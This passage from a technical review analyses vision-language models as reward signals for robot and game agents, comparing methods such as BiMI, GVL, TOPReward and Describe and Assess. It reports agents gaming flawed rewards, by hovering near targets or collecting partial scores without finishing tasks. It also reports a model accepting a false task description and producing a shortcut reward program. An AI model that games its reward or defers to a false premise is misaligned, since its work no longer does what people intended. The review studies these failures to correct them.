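| ELLM- (changes over time) | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 | −41% |

Both VLM rewards did worse than adding no reward, although the differences were small in *Montezuma's Revenge*. ELLM- scored transitions over time and still failed, so giving a model more frames is not enough. The team also tried X-CLIP, which was trained on captioned videos. On test examples from Crafter, only 21% of the matches it accepted were correct, compared with 98% for the CLIP version of ELLM-. The team suspects that the game's cartoonish graphics were the problem.

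Even a reward model that scored 98% on test examples did not produce good agents. The test examples resembled the expert play in the training data, whereas an agent that is still learning does many things an expert would never do. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs. In Minigrid, they often earned rewards before reaching the goal and sometimes got none when they reached it.

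The way rewards accumulated made this worse, because the agent moved on to the next instruction once its rewards for the current one totaled 2.0. It could therefore advance through the list by collecting small scores, without carrying out the instructions.

The VLM was not the only cause of the shortfall in Crafter. The team found that the agents were also hindered by the fixed list of instructions, which led towards mining a diamond and did not cover zombie attacks. The results are most persuasive for Minigrid, though its abstract shapes are also very unlike CLIP's training photographs.

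### Why false positives do more damage

To compare the two types of error, the team replaced the VLM with artificial rewards based on the game's internal data. One version gave no reward at some of the correct locations (false negatives). Another rewarded every correct location but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 at a certain percentage of other locations (false positives). The false positives lowered the agents' final scores more. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a given percentage of the whole map covers many more locations than the same percentage of the correct ones.

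A second experiment, in *Montezuma's Revenge*, used agents that already received an exploration reward called RND. It measured learning by the area under the reward curve, which is higher for agents that learn faster.

| Instruction reward added to RND | Success rate | Learning measure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Accurate | 100% | 0.608 |
| Small rewards near each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
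| Rewards for instructions in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

When the agents could earn rewards in any order, they kept heading for the exit door, the last instruction, without first fetching the key. Completing every instruction would still have earned the largest total reward, but most agents never did so.

In the theoretical argument, the VLM reward is an estimate, h(s), of the future reward available from state s, and V\*(s) is the true value under the best possible policy. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, V\*(s) is γ raised to the number of steps left. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent needs ten steps to reach the exit because it has to go back for the key. Then V\* = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. If the reward model wrongly scores the state as if the agent already had the key, the exit appears to be two steps away, and h = 0.9² = 0.81.

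Using h as an extra reward changes the problem that the agent is solving. The argument builds on an existing result that divides the agent's shortfall from the best policy into two parts. One is the regret from solving the changed problem imperfectly, and the other is a bias from solving the changed problem instead of the original one. The bias has an upper bound:

bias ≤ (1 − β)γ(A + B)

β lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value gives the guess more weight. The term A adds up how far h falls below V\* along the best policy's path. The term B adds up how far h exceeds the best achievable value in the changed problem, along the path of the agent's own policy. Both sums discount later steps.

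Call h *pessimistic* if, in every state, it is no higher than the best value one gets by looking one step ahead:

h(s) ≤ maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ E h(s′)]

When h is pessimistic, B cannot be positive, so A alone limits the bias. But a single false positive can make h no longer pessimistic. Suppose h is too high in state s but not in any state that can follow it. A one-step lookahead from s then gives at most V\*(s), which is less than h(s). B can now become positive and grow further, because overvalued states attract the agent and the agent's path determines B.

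This explains why false positives might be worse, but does not prove that they always are. A higher upper bound does not mean learning must be slower, and the team could not derive a closed-form bound for an overestimating h. Missed rewards also do harm, because they increase A.

The argument also assumes that the current state shows whether the agent has followed the instruction. This assumption fails for any task in which an earlier step leaves no trace in that state. The team acknowledges that some may find the assumption strong and that the theory lacks a rigorous foundation for models like ELLM-, which depend on the history.

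The theory also explains why accurate rewards for subtasks should help. Without useful rewards, learning resembles a random walk, whose expected duration grows with the square of the distance. Dividing the distance D into four equal parts cuts the expected time to a quarter, since 4 × (D/4)² = D²/4. This assumes that the instructions do not take the agent far out of its way, which was not quite true in *Montezuma's Revenge*. There, agents with only the exploration reward learned faster than agents with only an accurate instruction reward (0.550 against 0.287), because they found they could jump straight to a rope instead of following the expert's route.

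### Paying once for a clear match

The study's proposed remedy, BiMI, pays for each instruction only once, when the similarity exceeds a threshold q. The team calibrated the threshold on examples that really matched, with the aim of recognising at least 90% of them. The reward is

r = max(1[p(l | τ) ≥ q] − p(l), 0)

where p(l | τ) is the similarity between the instruction l and the trajectory τ. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the similarity reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The term p(l) is the share of steps in recent episodes at which the model considered the instruction fulfilled. If the similarity passes the threshold at 30% of all steps, the signal is probably not very informative, and the reward drops from 1 to 0.7.

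BiMI gives the reward only once, so in the orange example, hovering for 150 steps earns no more than hovering for one. With a threshold of 0.30, only the successful attempt gets the reward, but with a threshold of 0.27, the failed attempt gets it too. BiMI cannot separate a near miss from a success if the model gives them the same score.

| Reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
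| PixL2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| PixL2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| PixL2R with BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- with BiMI and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Minigrid scores doubled or tripled for PixL2R and rose by 74% for ELLM-, but without DEIR they remained well below the 55.5 that DEIR achieved alone. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, BiMI helped only a little by itself but a lot when combined with DEIR. The team attributes this to rare, reliable rewards marking the important points while the exploration reward guides the agent between them.

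BiMI lowered scores in Crafter, where an agent has to eat and drink repeatedly to stay alive. The p(l) term reduces the reward for instructions that the agent fulfils often. Without that term, giving the reward once slightly improved both models' Crafter scores. The best combination with DEIR still scored only 13.1, below the 16.8 of an agent without added reward.

Zhou and colleagues write that BiMI has not effectively solved the false-positive problem. They did not include BiMI in their comparisons, but its results in Crafter support their claim.

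### Correcting the scores during training

Fu and colleagues tried to repair the VLM scores directly. Their agents receive a true reward of 1 for success, plus the VLM score multiplied by a weight ρ, which they set to 0.05. The VLM scores can still outweigh the true reward. In the orange example, the success would have a return of 1 + 0.05 × 12.56 = 1.63, and the hovering failure 0.05 × 54.50 = 2.73. The success would have the higher return only if ρ were below about 0.024. In the team's tests, agents generally did poorly with a high ρ, while a low ρ could make learning slow or erratic.

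The repair leaves the VLM unchanged but adds a small trainable network to each of its two outputs. The training compares two frames at a time, one of which should score higher:

loss = max(0, score of worse frame − score of better frame + δ)

Frames from successful attempts should score higher than frames from failed ones, and later frames of a successful attempt should score higher than earlier ones. If a near miss scores 0.28, a success scores 0.31 and the margin δ is 0.1, the loss is 0.07. It reaches zero once the success leads by 0.1. Some comparisons between successful and failed attempts must be misleading, since their first few frames can be practically identical.

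The method needs a successful attempt to learn from, which an agent stuck beside the door handle will never produce. Fu and colleagues therefore had a second agent, trained only on the true reward, take turns with the first within an episode. Until the first success, the method can also rank frames by their similarity to an image of the goal. The following are average success rates on ten Meta-World tasks, with five runs each:

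| Training method | Average success |
|---|---|
| VLM score only | 0% |
| True reward only | 37% |
| True reward and LIV score | 28% |
| The same, with a second agent taking turns | 54% |
| The same, with corrected scores but no goal image | 70% |
| Full method, with goal image | 76% |

Adding the uncorrected score to the true reward made agents worse. Taking turns and correcting the scores each contributed over 20 percentage points to the full method's result. With CLIP instead of LIV, the full method raised the average from 38% to 70%. No version solved inserting a peg or picking up and placing an object. Both tasks require the agent to grasp something before moving it to the target, which the team considers too hard to discover with such rare rewards.

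The repair also depends on a true success signal, which many people hope a VLM will replace. Even after this repair, Zhou and colleagues found that the scores for an expert's button press were poorly aligned with progress. Their own method fine-tunes CLIP to separate the scene from the camera angle, divides the task into stages and applies the soft threshold described above. It outperformed FuRL on eight Meta-World tasks, but it still used the true reward and needed a target image for each stage.

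### Learning progress from successful videos

Liu and colleagues train a model to estimate how far apart two frames are in time. If frame u comes before frame v in an expert video of T frames, the correct answer is

d = (v − u)/(T − 1)

In a video of 101 frames, the distance from frame 20 to frame 70 is 0.5, and the distance from frame 70 back to frame 20 is −0.5. The model trains on both directions so that it learns to give negative values when the robot undoes its progress. During reinforcement learning, the reward is the estimated distance from each frame to the next, together with a true signal for success.

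The team compared TimeRewarder with three other models on one successful and one failed attempt at each of two tasks. In the failed basketball attempt, the robot grasped the ball but never lifted it. VIP, which compares each frame with an image of the goal, did not reward the grasp. PROGRESSOR, which estimates a frame's position between the start and the goal, did not distinguish further progress after the grasp. TimeRewarder partially rewarded the grasp, and its curves for the two attempts separated when the robot lifted the ball in the successful one. Rank2Reward, which learns which of two frames comes later, did about as well on this task.

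In the other failed attempt, the robot made the motions of opening a window in mid-air without touching the handle. VIP and Rank2Reward wrongly rewarded the motion, and PROGRESSOR's reward spiked early. TimeRewarder's curve rose only when the robot interacted with the window. Because the team picked these attempts as representative examples, the results show that TimeRewarder can tell such cases apart, but not how often it does.

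The training results are stronger evidence. With 100 expert videos per task, agents reached nearly perfect success on nine of ten Meta-World tasks within 200,000 steps. They also beat agents trained with the benchmark's hand-designed reward on nine tasks. Without the reversed pairs, performance fell sharply on two tasks where failed grasps are common, because the model scored those grasps as progress. A version that scored individual frames also did worse.

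The approach reduces the second problem, near misses that score too high, and gives roughly zero reward to an agent that stands still, but it does not recover missing information. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it has difficulty with tasks with frequent back-and-forth motions, as in their drawer example.

### Training a VLM to score each frame

Scoring frame by frame may still work despite these failures. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three separate versions of a generative VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, for this purpose. One estimates progress from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, one judges whether the task is complete, and one decides which of two frames is closer to the goal. The models can also receive the first frame of the episode for comparison.

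The training data came from 24 sources, including real robots, people handling objects and simulations. The team took 11 evenly spaced frames from each successful or demonstration video and, instead of labelling them by hand, used each frame's position in time as its correct progress score, so the frame halfway through counted as 0.5.

On new frames, the training reduced the mean absolute error of the progress score from 0.378 to 0.302, which is still large. If the test frames were spread evenly over the 11 possible labels, a model that always answered 0.5 would have an error of 0.273, although it would be useless as a reward. The fine-tuned model placed 50.6% of its scores within 0.2 of the label, while the constant model would place 45.5% there. Training barely changed the accuracy of completion judgments, which went from 69.23% to 69.38%.

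Wu and colleagues then used the scores to improve a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. On tasks from ManiSkill3, a robot simulator, they obtained these success rates:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-VL progress score, not fine-tuned | 54.4% |
| Fine-tuned comparison of two frames | 56.6% |
| Fine-tuned completion score | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuned progress score | 58.9% |
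| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

The progress score achieved about two thirds of the improvement that the simulator's reward did, but the whole improvement was only 3.3 percentage points, and the team trained only one policy per reward. The reported standard deviations of around two or three points cover repeated tests of the same policy, not variation between training runs. The results suggest that a frame score can be useful for a policy that is already fairly competent, but they are not strong evidence that it is nearly as good as the simulator's reward.

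The training mainly addresses the second of the three causes of failure, by making the score depend more on progress in robot tasks. It does not remove that cause, because the labels come from successful attempts and demonstrations. A robot that holds the orange beside the bowl and never lets go looks much like a successful robot shortly before it finishes, so it would probably get a high score.

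The first cause also remains, because the initial frame shows what has changed since the start but cannot reveal a hidden contact or a step that left no visible trace. The third cause remains whenever the algorithm adds up progress scores. If episodes end on success, a robot whose score rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 50 steps collects a total of about 25, while one that hovers at 0.9 for 150 steps collects 135.

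Wu and colleagues avoided this sum in their tests on real robots. They recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks, scored up to ten frames of each attempt and averaged the three highest scores. They then trained the policy to imitate the attempts with high averages. Success rates, measured over 60 trials per task, rose from 38% to 57% for putting a toy giraffe in a bowl, from 43% to 55% for stacking a can on a cube, from 47% to 62% for opening a drawer, and from 8% to 88% for pulling a tissue out of a box.

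Scores from the original Qwen3-VL led to an even better result with the tissue, 95%, but reduced success with the drawer from 47% to 18%. Fine-tuning thus made the score more dependable across tasks, though not better on every task. Because the method averages the highest scores, a robot can't get a higher score by hovering longer, but one that almost places the can and then drops it can still score high.

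## Scoring the whole sequence

A reward model cannot judge some tasks from the last frame alone and needs several ordered frames or the whole video. A task may specify an order, such as reaching a triangle and then a circle. It may restrict the path, as in "move the bowl of skittles without crashing". Or it may consist of an event that the last frame doesn't show, such as pressing a key, or putting a bottle opener in a drawer and closing it.

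The video still has to show the event. Liang and colleagues gave reward models videos of the same successful drawer attempt from two cameras. The front camera showed every step, while the wrist camera faced the front of the drawer and missed the moment when the robot put the opener inside. Most of the models gave credit only for the front-camera video. Withholding credit for the wrist-camera video was defensible given what it showed, but it gives the policy a false negative because the attempt succeeded.

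### Why averaging frames loses the order

The simplest way to score a video with CLIP is to turn each frame into a vector, average the vectors and compare the average with the sentence:

v = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so shuffling or reversing the frames changes neither v nor the score for any sentence.

Suppose the frame at the triangle has the vector (1, 0) and the frame at the circle has (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5) regardless of which shape the robot reaches first. If "reach the triangle, then the circle" has the vector (0.6, 0.8), both videos score 0.99. Adding a second sentence with the opposite order does not help, because whichever sentence scores higher for one video also scores higher for the other. The model therefore matches exactly one of the two videos to the correct sentence.

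Adding up frame scores has the same flaw. Discounting makes the order matter, but only by giving more weight to early frames, regardless of which order the sentence asks for. Averaging may still capture some information about order, because doing things in a different order often produces different frames. For example, if the robot puts a lemon in the bowl before the orange, some frames show only the lemon in the bowl.

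A model has to treat the same frame differently depending on its position to register order directly. A recurrent network does this by processing frames one after another. Most current VLMs do it by attaching a position number to each frame.

### When the latest frame is enough

Many tasks don't need any of this. The PixL2R reward model of Goyal and colleagues reads the agent's trajectory so far through a recurrent network. To find out whether the sequence mattered, the team trained one version on only the latest frame and another on the average of all frames. It then added each version's output to a hand-designed dense reward and counted successful episodes in 16 scenarios with a simulated arm:

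| Input to the language reward | Average number of successful episodes |
|---|---|
| No language reward | 79.4 |
| Full sequence | 126.9 |
| Latest frame only | 133.5 |
| Average of all frames | 78.4 |

Using only the latest frame worked at least as well as using the full sequence, while using the average of the frames worked no better than having no language reward. The team argues that the latest frame shows how far these tasks have progressed, whereas an unordered set of frames does not show which way the robot is moving, but a single frame does not show that either. A likelier reason is that the average mixes the current state with all the earlier ones, so after 100 frames a new one contributes only 1%.

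Extra cameras mattered more than extra frames. With one viewpoint instead of three, the full-sequence version averaged 100.4 successes.

The tasks included pressing a button and opening a window, and Goyal and colleagues warn that the result depends on the domain. Ignoring the instruction's word order also did no harm (138.3 successes), though it probably would for instructions that contain "then". The experiment is good evidence that a sequence score is unnecessary when the current frame shows the agent's progress, but it provides little evidence about the tasks at the start of this section.

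### RoboCLIP: one reward at the end

An early reward for whole videos came from Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCLIP*. They used S3D, an embedding model that had learned from short clips of people doing everyday activities, paired with text. The clips contained no robots. The reward works as follows:

1. The agent finishes an episode of 128 frames, and the program keeps 32 of them, the number S3D expects.
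2. S3D turns the 32 frames into a single vector, z_v.
3. S3D also turns the task description into a vector, z_d. The description can be a sentence or a video of someone doing the task.
4. The agent receives the dot product of the two vectors at the last step and nothing before it:

r(t) = 0 for t < T, and r(T) = z_d · z_v

The agent receives the reward only once, so hovering does not increase it. The disadvantage is that the learning algorithm has to infer from a single number which of the 128 steps mattered.

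The team first trained agents on this reward alone in three Meta-World tasks: closing a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button. The agents, given only a sentence describing the task, earned more than twice the true reward of agents trained with GAIL and AIRL, two methods that learn a reward from demonstrations. GAIL and AIRL had access to the simulator's state, but each received only one demonstration, and they usually need many.

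S3D matched sentences to videos less well in a simulated kitchen, so the team described each task there with one video of a robot doing it. The agents learned to move a kettle and open two cabinets. In one demonstration the robot twirled its wrist, and the trained agent did the same. The agent missed the handle but opened the cabinet by pushing near the hinge. The score evidently reflected the motion as well as the outcome, which is useful when the motion is part of the task but otherwise a distraction.

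When the team replaced S3D with CLIP and scored only the last image, the agents got no useful signal. The PixL2R result, which looks like the opposite, came from a model that Goyal and colleagues had trained on videos of the same tasks, whereas this CLIP model had no such training. S3D and CLIP also learned from different data, so the number of frames may not explain the difference between them.

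In harder tasks, such as opening a tap, RoboCLIP's agent often approached the object without finishing the task, and needed further training on a demonstration with recorded actions. Using several demonstration videos instead of one made the reward worse. The team also used the true reward to choose the best checkpoint, but someone using the method on a real robot would not have that reward.

### ViSTa: a test of action order

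RoboCLIP's tasks each involved a single action. *ViSTa Dataset* (Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues, 2024) tests whether VLMs can judge a series of actions, using more than 4,000 videos with step-by-step descriptions. Over 3,000 of the videos come from a simulated home, more than 900 from the real world and 53 from Minecraft. They are divided into eight levels, from one action at level 1 to eight actions at level 8.

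The model has to match each video to its description. In the *permutation problems*, the videos show the same actions in different orders. For example, in one video a person puts a fork in a sink, turns the water on and picks the fork up again, while in another the person picks up the fork, puts it in the sink and then turns the water on. Recognising the fork, the sink and the water does not help tell these apart. In the *general problems*, the videos differ in some of the actions themselves.

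The team tested three models:

- CLIP, with the vectors of 32 frames averaged, so that it had no information about order.
- ViCLIP, a smaller embedding model that processes eight frames as a video.
- GPT-4o, which described 16 frames and then, in a separate conversation without the images, rated how well each candidate description fitted its own.

CLIP, ViCLIP and GPT-4o all recognised objects well. On the permutation problems, CLIP and ViCLIP scored barely above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. GPT-4o did better on short sequences, but its score began to fall after four actions and was down to about half by eight.

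CLIP did much better on the general problems and maintained its score through level 8, although it could not use the order at all. It could often find the right description from the objects alone. A high score on a benchmark of long, multi-step videos therefore does not necessarily show that a model understands order.

The steady decline comes mainly from the simulated home. In the real-world videos, longer tasks did not lead to a large drop, but there were too few of them to be sure.

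### Event order in newer models

These results are dated, since GPT-4o is from 2024. There seem to be no published ViSTa scores for newer models, but several tests from 2026 address the same weakness.

*EvOrderBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell which of two actions in a real video happened first, given four or six frames. In some questions the frames establish the order, and in others they show both actions but not which came first. On the answerable questions, the best open-weight models were nearly as accurate as three closed ones. On the unanswerable ones, no open-weight model declined to answer more than 83% of the time, while each closed model did so at least 90% of the time. A reward model that guesses in such cases will sometimes reward the wrong order. This risk arises when frames are sparse, because eight evenly spaced frames from a one-minute video are more than eight seconds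 apart, and a robot can do two things in that time.

Some models make little use of frame order even when they have it. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) put 105 questions about short videos to Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that several robot reward models build on. It answered 37% correctly with the frames in order, 40% with the frames shuffled and 17% with no frames. Seeing the frames clearly helped, but their order did not, at least on these questions, since the difference between ordered and shuffled frames is well within the margin of error.

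Molmo2, another open model, does use order, but it relies on the frames' position numbers rather than on what they show. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) played videos backwards but gave each frame its original position number. Molmo2 then reported the events as if the video were running forwards, almost as accurately as usual. This does no harm while the numbers are right, but it is a reason for caution with any method that rearranges the frames.

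### GVL: shuffling the frames

One widely used method rearranges them on purpose. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, found that a VLM given a video in order tends to report steadily rising progress, whatever the robot does. Videos usually show something getting done, and the easiest answer is to count upwards. Their method, GVL, removes this shortcut:

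1. The program takes 30 frames from the video.
2. It shows the VLM the first frame and states that the task is 0% complete there.
3. It shows the frames in random order, and the prompt warns the model about this.
4. For each frame, the model writes a short description and a completion percentage. It can see its earlier answers, which helps to keep the percentages consistent.
5. The program puts the percentages back in chronological order, which gives a progress curve.

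The fixed first frame is necessary because many robot videos would look just as plausible backwards. Without it, the model could not distinguish filling the bowl from emptying it.

Ma and colleagues measured the result by value-order correlation, which is 1 if the predicted progress rises in the same order as the frames and −1 if it rises in the reverse order. Using Gemini 1.5 Pro, GVL averaged 0.74 on demonstrations from the RT-1 robot dataset. When the same model received one frame at a time, the average was −0.08. Leaving the frames in order produced high correlations for successes and failures alike, so the correlations could not be used to tell the two apart.

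GVL did much worse on 250 longer tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress, with a median correlation of 0.12. Adding one solved example to the prompt, with shuffled frames and their correct percentages, raised the median to 0.37. A video of a person doing the task also helped.

The team then used GVL's scores to train policies for seven real tasks, giving more weight to actions followed by a rise in progress. Compared with ordinary imitation, success rose on four tasks, stayed the same on one and fell on two. On the two that got worse, opening a drawer and removing gears, the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.19. The overhead camera did not show progress clearly enough. With ten trials per task, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

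Shuffling has a price. GVL gives the model every frame but hides the order, so it works best if each frame shows by itself how far the task has got. *RM-VLM* (2026) tested this on 200 perfect attempts at reaching a triangle and then a circle:

| Method | Value-order correlation |
|---|---|
| GVL | 0.541 |
| GVL, with visited objects coloured yellow | 0.878 |
| GVL, applied separately to each part of the task | 0.986 |

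The yellow colouring adds the missing history to the image, which is possible in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. The third version has a VLM detect when the robot reaches the triangle, splits the video there and runs GVL on each part. This is probably the better choice for a real robot if the VLM finds the boundary reliably.

Ma and colleagues also expect problems with repetitive tasks such as wiping and stirring, where frames from the beginning and the end look the same.

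### TOPReward: the probability of "True"

GVL needs a model that can follow a long prompt and produce 30 sensible percentages. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that open models often fail at this even when they understand the video. Their method does not ask for a number at all:

1. The program takes the video from the beginning up to time t, in the normal order.
2. The prompt states that the video shows a robot completing the task, asks whether this is true, and stops just before the answer.
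3. The program reads off the probability that the model gives to "True" as the next word.
4. It repeats this for longer and longer stretches of the video.

The reward is the logarithm of that probability:

r_t = log p("True" | video up to t, task)

The score uses only what has happened so far, so it can serve as a reward during the episode, whereas GVL can produce scores only after the episode ends.

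To draw a progress curve, the team rescales each video's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. An invented example illustrates why these rescaled scores should not be used to compare attempts:

| | After a third | After two thirds | Full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success: probability of "True" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Success: log probability | −3.91 | −2.30 | −0.51 |
| Success: rescaled | 0 | 0.47 | 1 |
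| Failure: probability of "True" | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Failure: log probability | −3.91 | −3.51 | −3.22 |
| Failure: rescaled | 0 | 0.58 | 1 |

Both rescaled curves end at 1, although the model assigned the failed attempt only a 4% chance of being complete. The unscaled scores preserve the difference between the two. Chen and colleagues use the rescaled version only for charts and for measuring progress within a video.

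The wording of the question also matters. The team tried scoring the probability of the whole instruction given the video, but this worked less well. They suspect that an apple anywhere in the video makes the word "apple" more likely, whether or not the robot has peeled it.

On successful attempts from the team's own real-robot dataset, TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B reached a value-order correlation of 0.942, compared with 0.316 for GVL with the same model. A model that simply raised its score over time would also do well on this measure, so the team checked whether the instruction made a difference. The average score was −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with one from another task, equivalent to probabilities of about 0.19 and 0.006. The score therefore depends on the task, not just on the length of the video.

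The team also used the scores to decide which parts of 50 demonstrations a policy should imitate most closely. This improved results on all six real tasks. Successes at picking up a cube, for example, rose from 7 to 10 in ten trials. The three hardest tasks gained at most about 1.3 successes per ten trials.

TOPReward is sensitive to prompt formatting. Chat models normally wrap each message in special markers, and adding these markers lowered the correlation for Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.945 to 0.500 on three sets of robot videos. Gemini's interface requires them, which may be why GVL did better than TOPReward on Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.572 against 0.430). Some closed models, including Gemini 3, do not provide access to the probabilities, so TOPReward cannot run on them.

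### The tendency to assume success

A prompt that names a task can also lead a model to treat a video as showing that task when it doesn't. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, described it as a robot unfolding the shirt, and asked for a reward at each time step. The model did not point out the error. It wrote a short program that used the amount of pixel change between consecutive frames as the reward, so a robot waving its arm would also have scored well.

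Memmel and colleagues call this confirmation bias and attribute it to training on human feedback, which can make models less likely to contradict the user. The example shows a model accepting a false description, but the program would have been just as useless with the correct instruction, so a tendency to take shortcuts explains it about as well as bias does.

Newer models make related mistakes. Liang and colleagues show an attempt in which a robot drops a product into the wrong basket, which should return its progress to zero. The scores from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna kept rising, and Opus ended at full progress. In another attempt, a robot fails three times before getting two flowers to stay in a vase. The correct final score is 0.5, but Opus ended near zero because it raised its score each time the robot carried a flower and lowered it afterwards, whether or not the flower stayed.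 So the scores can be too low as well as too high. These are selected cases and don't show how often such errors happen.

### Describe and Assess

The remedy proposed by Memmel and colleagues, Describe and Assess (D&A), keeps the task away from the model while it describes the video. Wybitul and colleagues had already separated description from scoring for GPT-4o, because it worked significantly better than doing both at once. D&A goes further:

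1. The program picks a small number of frames, for example eight.
2. A VLM receives the frames and the instruction and lists the objects in the scene, including those that have nothing to do with the task.
3. In a new conversation, the VLM receives the frames and the object list, but not the instruction. It describes what happens in each frame. The prompt warns that the robot may do things that make no sense, and forbids guessing at its intentions.
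4. In another conversation, the model receives the instruction and the descriptions, but not the images. It first writes down what the scene would look like if the task were completely finished.
5. It then scores each frame from 0 to 100% by how close the description comes to that criterion. The score can go down as well as up.
6. The program fills in the scores between the chosen frames by drawing straight lines.

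The scoring rules are strict about objects. If the task calls for a banana and the descriptions mention only an ice cream cone, the model may not treat the cone as a substitute. If none of the required objects appear, every frame gets zero.

In one example, the robot had to measure out exactly 16 g of coffee beans. The descriptions included the scale's reading, which stopped at 14.8 g, and the final score was 92%. In another, the robot had to turn on a light bulb. It touched the switch without flipping it, and its score rose to 30%, then fell back to zero by the end because the bulb was still off. A model that simply raised the score as the sequence went on would have missed both failures.

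The description is not completely blind to the instruction, because the object list comes from a step that has seen it, and the list's wording could hint at the task. The team accepts this because a description written without the list may leave out the one object that matters or refer to it too vaguely. For instance, a robot asked to move a particular book cannot get proper credit if the description just says "a book".

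### Results on recorded attempts

Memmel and colleagues built a benchmark of 54 videos, half successes and half failures, covering 14 tasks for a two-armed robot. They wrote each instruction in ten ways. Their main measure was Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they agree completely. They used it to check whether successes get higher final scores than failures.

The table also gives results on RoboRewardBenchmark, where models grade attempts from 1 to 5. These results are average errors, so lower is better.

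| Method | VLM | Kendall's tau, D&A's benchmark | Average error, RoboRewardBenchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| D&A | GPT-6 Astra | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| D&A | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Robometer | trained on robot data | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Direct question | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| RoboReward | trained on robot data | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| GVL | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.27 | 1.34 |
| TOPReward | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.24 | 1.80 |

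The comparison with GVL is fair because both used Gemini 3 Flash. TOPReward had to use a much smaller model, though the team found that larger ones did not help it. Surprisingly, GVL did worse than asking Gemini 3 Flash for the progress of each frame in order. In 2024 Ma and colleagues had found such direct questions nearly useless with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models seem to need shuffling less and to lose information when the frames are out of order.

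The task "hit the enter key" shows how scoring the whole sequence can help. Pressing the key briefly changes the screen, but the last frame does not show the change. In the failed attempt, the gripper comes close to the right key without pressing it. D&A's score ended near 1 for the success and near 0 for the failure. GVL, TOPReward and the direct question gave both attempts high scores, and Robometer scored them about the same. For this benchmark, the team sampled more frames from longer videos because eight frames might have missed such details.

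Despite this poor result, TOPReward separated successes from failures very well in its own paper. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a random success outscored a random failure about 94% of the time. But Chen and colleagues used a more elaborate score for that test, combining the rise in the probability of "True" relative to "False" with a separate yes-or-no question about the full video. Memmel and colleagues compared the final scores of the basic method, on different tasks that were meant to be hard. The combined score is probably the better choice for detecting success with TOPReward.

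D&A's advantage shrinks with stronger models. On RBM-EVAL-OOD, a benchmark from the Robometer team, D&A reached a tau of 0.734 with Gemini 4 Argon and 0.714 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 0.648 for Robometer. But asking Gemini 4 Argon directly worked about as well. Memmel and colleagues suspect that this model had trained on the benchmark's data, since D&A still improved the model's results on their own videos. Memmel's team describes D&A as the best method on all three benchmarks, but on RoboRewardBenchmark, asking GPT-5.5 directly on its highest reasoning setting gave an error of 0.63, the same as D&A with the newer GPT-6 Astra.

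### Which parts of D&A help

The team tested the components separately on RBM-EVAL-OOD with Gemini 3.7 Flash:

| Success criterion | Description without the task | Object list | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.486 |
| yes | no | no | 0.561 |
| no | yes | no | 0.343 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.457 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.546 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.626 |

Hiding the task from the describer makes the score worse unless the describer has the object list. With the list, hiding the task improves tau by 0.06 over asking a direct question, and adding the success criterion improves it by another 0.08.

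The paper's text reports an improvement of 0.18 from the success criterion and 0.26 from the full method, but the figures in its table work out to 0.075 and 0.14. The larger numbers may come from an earlier run or a different model. The table's figures are safer to rely on, and they show a useful improvement from the full method, about half the size reported in the text.

Longer reasoning does not seem to explain the gain. On each of four older Gemini models, D&A with "low" thinking beat a direct question with "medium" thinking. On three of the four, D&A also did better with low thinking than with medium.

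### From scores to a trained robot

In one experiment, a real robot arm had to put the fruit in a bowl. Its starting policy kept picking up an ice cream cone instead of the banana and succeeded 10% of the time. The team left that policy unchanged and trained a small second policy to steer it, using D&A's progress score as the reward at every step. After about 90 minutes, the robot succeeded 100% of the time. When the team used TOPReward instead, the success rate ended up at 5%, because TOPReward also gave high rewards to attempts with the cone.

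This task suited D&A particularly well because the main error, picking the wrong object, is easy to describe and receives a score of zero under the scoring rules. The starting policy also succeeded often enough to provide good examples. Giving the progress score as a reward at every step still lets the policy collect reward by hovering, but that did not prevent learning here. This is only one task, and a subtler error would be a harder test.

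The descriptions can also explain failures. In a simulator, the team had a VLM planner write a program for the robot and try again after each failure, up to 25 times. The planner solved 11.4% of the starting situations when it had no record of earlier attempts, 40.6% when it could see its earlier programs and whether they had worked, and 51.4% when it also received D&A's description of what went wrong.

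### What D&A cannot score

D&A's scores depend on what the description contains. The model that assigns them does not receive the images, so it cannot recover details the describer omitted or correct ones it invented. Some details are also hard to put into words. A description may be no more precise than "the gripper is close to the key", whether the distance is one millimetre or ten. For tasks such as inserting a peg, a score based on text is likely to be too coarse.

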